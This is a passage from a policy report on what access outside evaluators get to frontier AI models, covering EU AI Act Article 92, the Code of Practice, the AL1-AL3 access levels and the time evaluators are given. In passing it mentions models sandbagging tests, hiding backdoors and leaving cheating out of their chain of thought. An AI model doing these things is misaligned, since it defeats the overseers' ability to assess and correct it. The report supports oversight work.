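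The power also has limits. The list of possible access covers the model and the machines it runs on. It does not mention training logs, rewards or earlier checkpoints, though the Commission might reach some of these through the clause on employees' access or its separate power to request documents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. It is therefore doubtful that the Commission could have used Article 92 before the Hugging Face attack to examine the research model behind most of it.

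### What "appropriate" access means

Article 92 is a tool for investigations. The more routine expectations are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign it that year.

Charnock and colleagues went through the Code to establish what its signatories owe to outside evaluators. They found several fairly specific provisions:

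- For monitoring after a release, evaluators should get the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards, along with the chains of thought.
- Where appropriate for the risk and the method, evaluation teams should get the system prompt, the training data, the test sets, earlier test results and the document that sets out how the model should behave.
- Evaluations should examine whether the safeguards work, including when someone is trying to get around them.
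- For most evaluations, at least 20 business days is an appropriate length of time.

The Code also requires signatories to keep detailed records of their safety and risk management work for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. These records could help a later investigation, but they do not necessarily include the raw training transcripts that investigators would need to find out what a model learned to hide.

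Beyond this, the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what an evaluator should be able to do with the model. There are reasons to be vague, since testing whether a model can persuade voters requires different access from testing whether it can break into a network, and a detailed list written in 2025 would probably be out of date by now. The Code instead refers to three standards. "Best practice" means the techniques that developers accept as the best for assessing and reducing serious risks, "the state of the art" means the forefront of research and technology, and "more innovative" methods go beyond the state of the art. Following one of the first two is not always enough to comply.

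The weakness of this approach is that the minimum standard depends on what developers already do. If they all give evaluators a week and a chat interface, a company can argue that this is best practice. The fixed period of 20 business days is harder to dispute, which makes it one of the Code's more useful provisions.

### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a more concrete interpretation. They defined three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and matched them to the Code's three standards. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to test it, and includes everything in the level below:

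| Level and standard | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Prompts and answers, chains of thought, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, filters on or off | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days | A minor update to an existing model |
| AL2, "the state of the art" | Retraining on the evaluator's own data, token probabilities, the filters' responses | Detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | A new model with a significant jump in ability |
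| AL3, "more innovative" | Activations, gradients, full access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | A release that depends on the result of the evaluation |

Suppose a company makes a small improvement to its chatbot's writing style. Under AL1, an evaluator would spend four weeks sending prompts to the model with its filters on and off, reading its reasoning, and comparing it with the system prompt. For a new model that was much better at biology, AL2 would also let the evaluator retrain it on biology examples to check whether a low score was real. If the company planned to release that model only if the evaluator found no sign of sandbagging, AL3 would also give the evaluator the model's activations and the full transcripts of the company's own tests.

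AL1 gives more access than its label of "minimal information" suggests, since it includes helpful-only models and earlier checkpoints, which few ordinary customers can query. Charnock and colleagues include these partly by inference from the Code, which requires signatories to provide lightly safeguarded versions and chains of thought for monitoring after release. They reason that providing them for a full assessment before release should carry similar costs and security risks. The inference is sensible, but a developer could reply that an unreleased model is more sensitive and that the Code does not spell out the requirement.

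Some information at this level may rest only on the developer's word. For instance, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings on GPT-5 did not contradict the company's internal results. An evaluator with AL2 access would get a description of the internal tests, and one with AL3 access could read the test transcripts and check the claim directly.

The second level, AL2, is the most important for claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because it is the first to include retraining. Charnock and colleagues count retraining on an evaluator's own examples as grey-box access, and reserve white-box access for evaluators who can also change the formula that scores the model during training. They think frontier companies could clearly provide AL2. Developers had already offered parts of it separately, such as retraining through an API. OpenAI and Anthropic had also given British and American government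 testers details of how their safeguards worked, including known weaknesses.

They placed AL3 beyond the state of the art because, when they wrote, no outside evaluator had publicly tried white-box methods on a proprietary model. By November, Goodfire had an agreement to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. If other companies make similar agreements, refusing white-box access may eventually mean falling behind the state of the art rather than just declining to experiment.

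### A week instead of four

Evaluators' access fell short of the Code most clearly in the time they were given. Charnock and colleagues found that companies often gave evaluators days rather than weeks. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week for each model, roughly a quarter of the Code's 20 business days. No company appeared to have given any outside evaluator more than 20 business days.

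With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests and look for obvious faults, but they rarely have time to write new tests or repeat tests that went wrong. More documents would not help much, because nobody would have time to read them. Deeper access to the model, such as token probabilities, could make up for some of the lost time, but not all of it. No amount of documentation will make a hidden backdoor easy to find by sending prompts.

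The proposal is not quite consistent about time. It describes evaluators as having too little time to design their own tests at AL1 and enough at AL2, but sets the same minimum of 20 business days for both. AL2 involves more work, so an evaluator given the same 20 days might have less time for each task.

The levels also have a larger gap. Charnock and colleagues designed them for tests of dangerous abilities, and even AL3 does not list a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, the rewards it received for them, or the logs of what its copies did inside the company. An evaluator with access to everything listed could still be unable to tell whether training had taught the model to leave cheating out of its chain of thought.

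### Standards from evaluators and developers

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). METR staff helped to write the standard. As Charnock and colleagues quote it, AEF-1 calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It also recommends that evaluators see system prompts, information about the training process and data, existing internal results and known weaknesses, where these are relevant.

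"Sufficient" leaves as much room for argument as "appropriate", but the rest of the sentence ties access to the thing being assessed. An evaluator who has promised to check a model's hidden abilities can therefore object that a chat interface is not sufficient, while one who only wants to know whether a product refuses certain requests cannot.

However, AEF-1 seems too narrow on retraining. It recommends that evaluators be able to retrain a model if its users can, but someone who steals the weights can retrain the model even if its users can't.

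Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes how its members can bring in outside assessors "where appropriate" to confirm internal results, add independence or supply missing expertise. Outside assessment is described as a complement to the work of the company's own teams. A developer could decide that it was not appropriate for a particular model and still be following the guidance.

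METR's proposals of October 14, 2026, concern the evaluator's freedom more than the technology. According to CNA, METR asked developers to let evaluators interview staff in private, publish their assessments promptly, and disclose what they could not see and what the company had removed. The access list in the Commission's regulation gives examiners access to the machines but covers none of these requests.

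Dismissals at OpenAI in the same month showed why private interviews might matter. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that the company dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni added that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, but employees who believe Balesni will probably be careful about what they tell an evaluator, especially if the company chose them for the interview.

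Another reason to look beyond the model, according to Apollo Research, is that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model is running and what staff do after an alarm. An evaluator could not learn either of these from the model's weights.

### The White House accord

In the United States, the voluntary White House accord encourages AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted by CNBC). CNBC notes that the accord leaves open how much access these outsiders will have, whom they will report to and who will pay them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that money was a large part of the problem, because evaluators need a workable way to support themselves.

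The companies' responses show how much the accord's wording permits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions the accord when announcing that METR's team would get access similar to an employee's. OpenAI presents its four pilots as part of its commitments under the accord, although one pilot is a six-week study of a handful of models. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's claim to be honouring the accord is plausible. A company that hired one evaluator and gave it an ordinary customer account might be able to make the same claim.

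Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised embedded evaluators, which goes further than the accord. But either company can withdraw its promise, and neither promise binds the other four companies that signed the accord.

### The comparison with CMIP

CMIP has no power over climate centres either. Its requirements apply only to centres that choose to take part, and cover only outputs and documentation. A centre that withheld its files would be missing from the archive. CMIP has no counterpart to Article 92, under which an official could demand to see the program itself.

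Within those limits, CMIP is much more exact than any of the AI rules. A centre that joins can look up which experiments to run, which variables to save, how to average them and what to write about its model. An AI developer that signs the Code must give its evaluators appropriate access and, in most cases, 20 business days. Two developers could both comply and still produce evaluations that nobody can compare if one allowed retraining and the other did not.

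CMIP can depend on volunteers partly because centres want other scientists to use their results. A developer whose model might do badly has less reason to volunteer, even though testing that model matters more to the public. Article 92 can apply to an unwilling developer in the EU market, whether or not it has signed the Code. But the results go first to the Commission, which must protect business secrets, whereas anyone can download a CMIP file and check the analysis.
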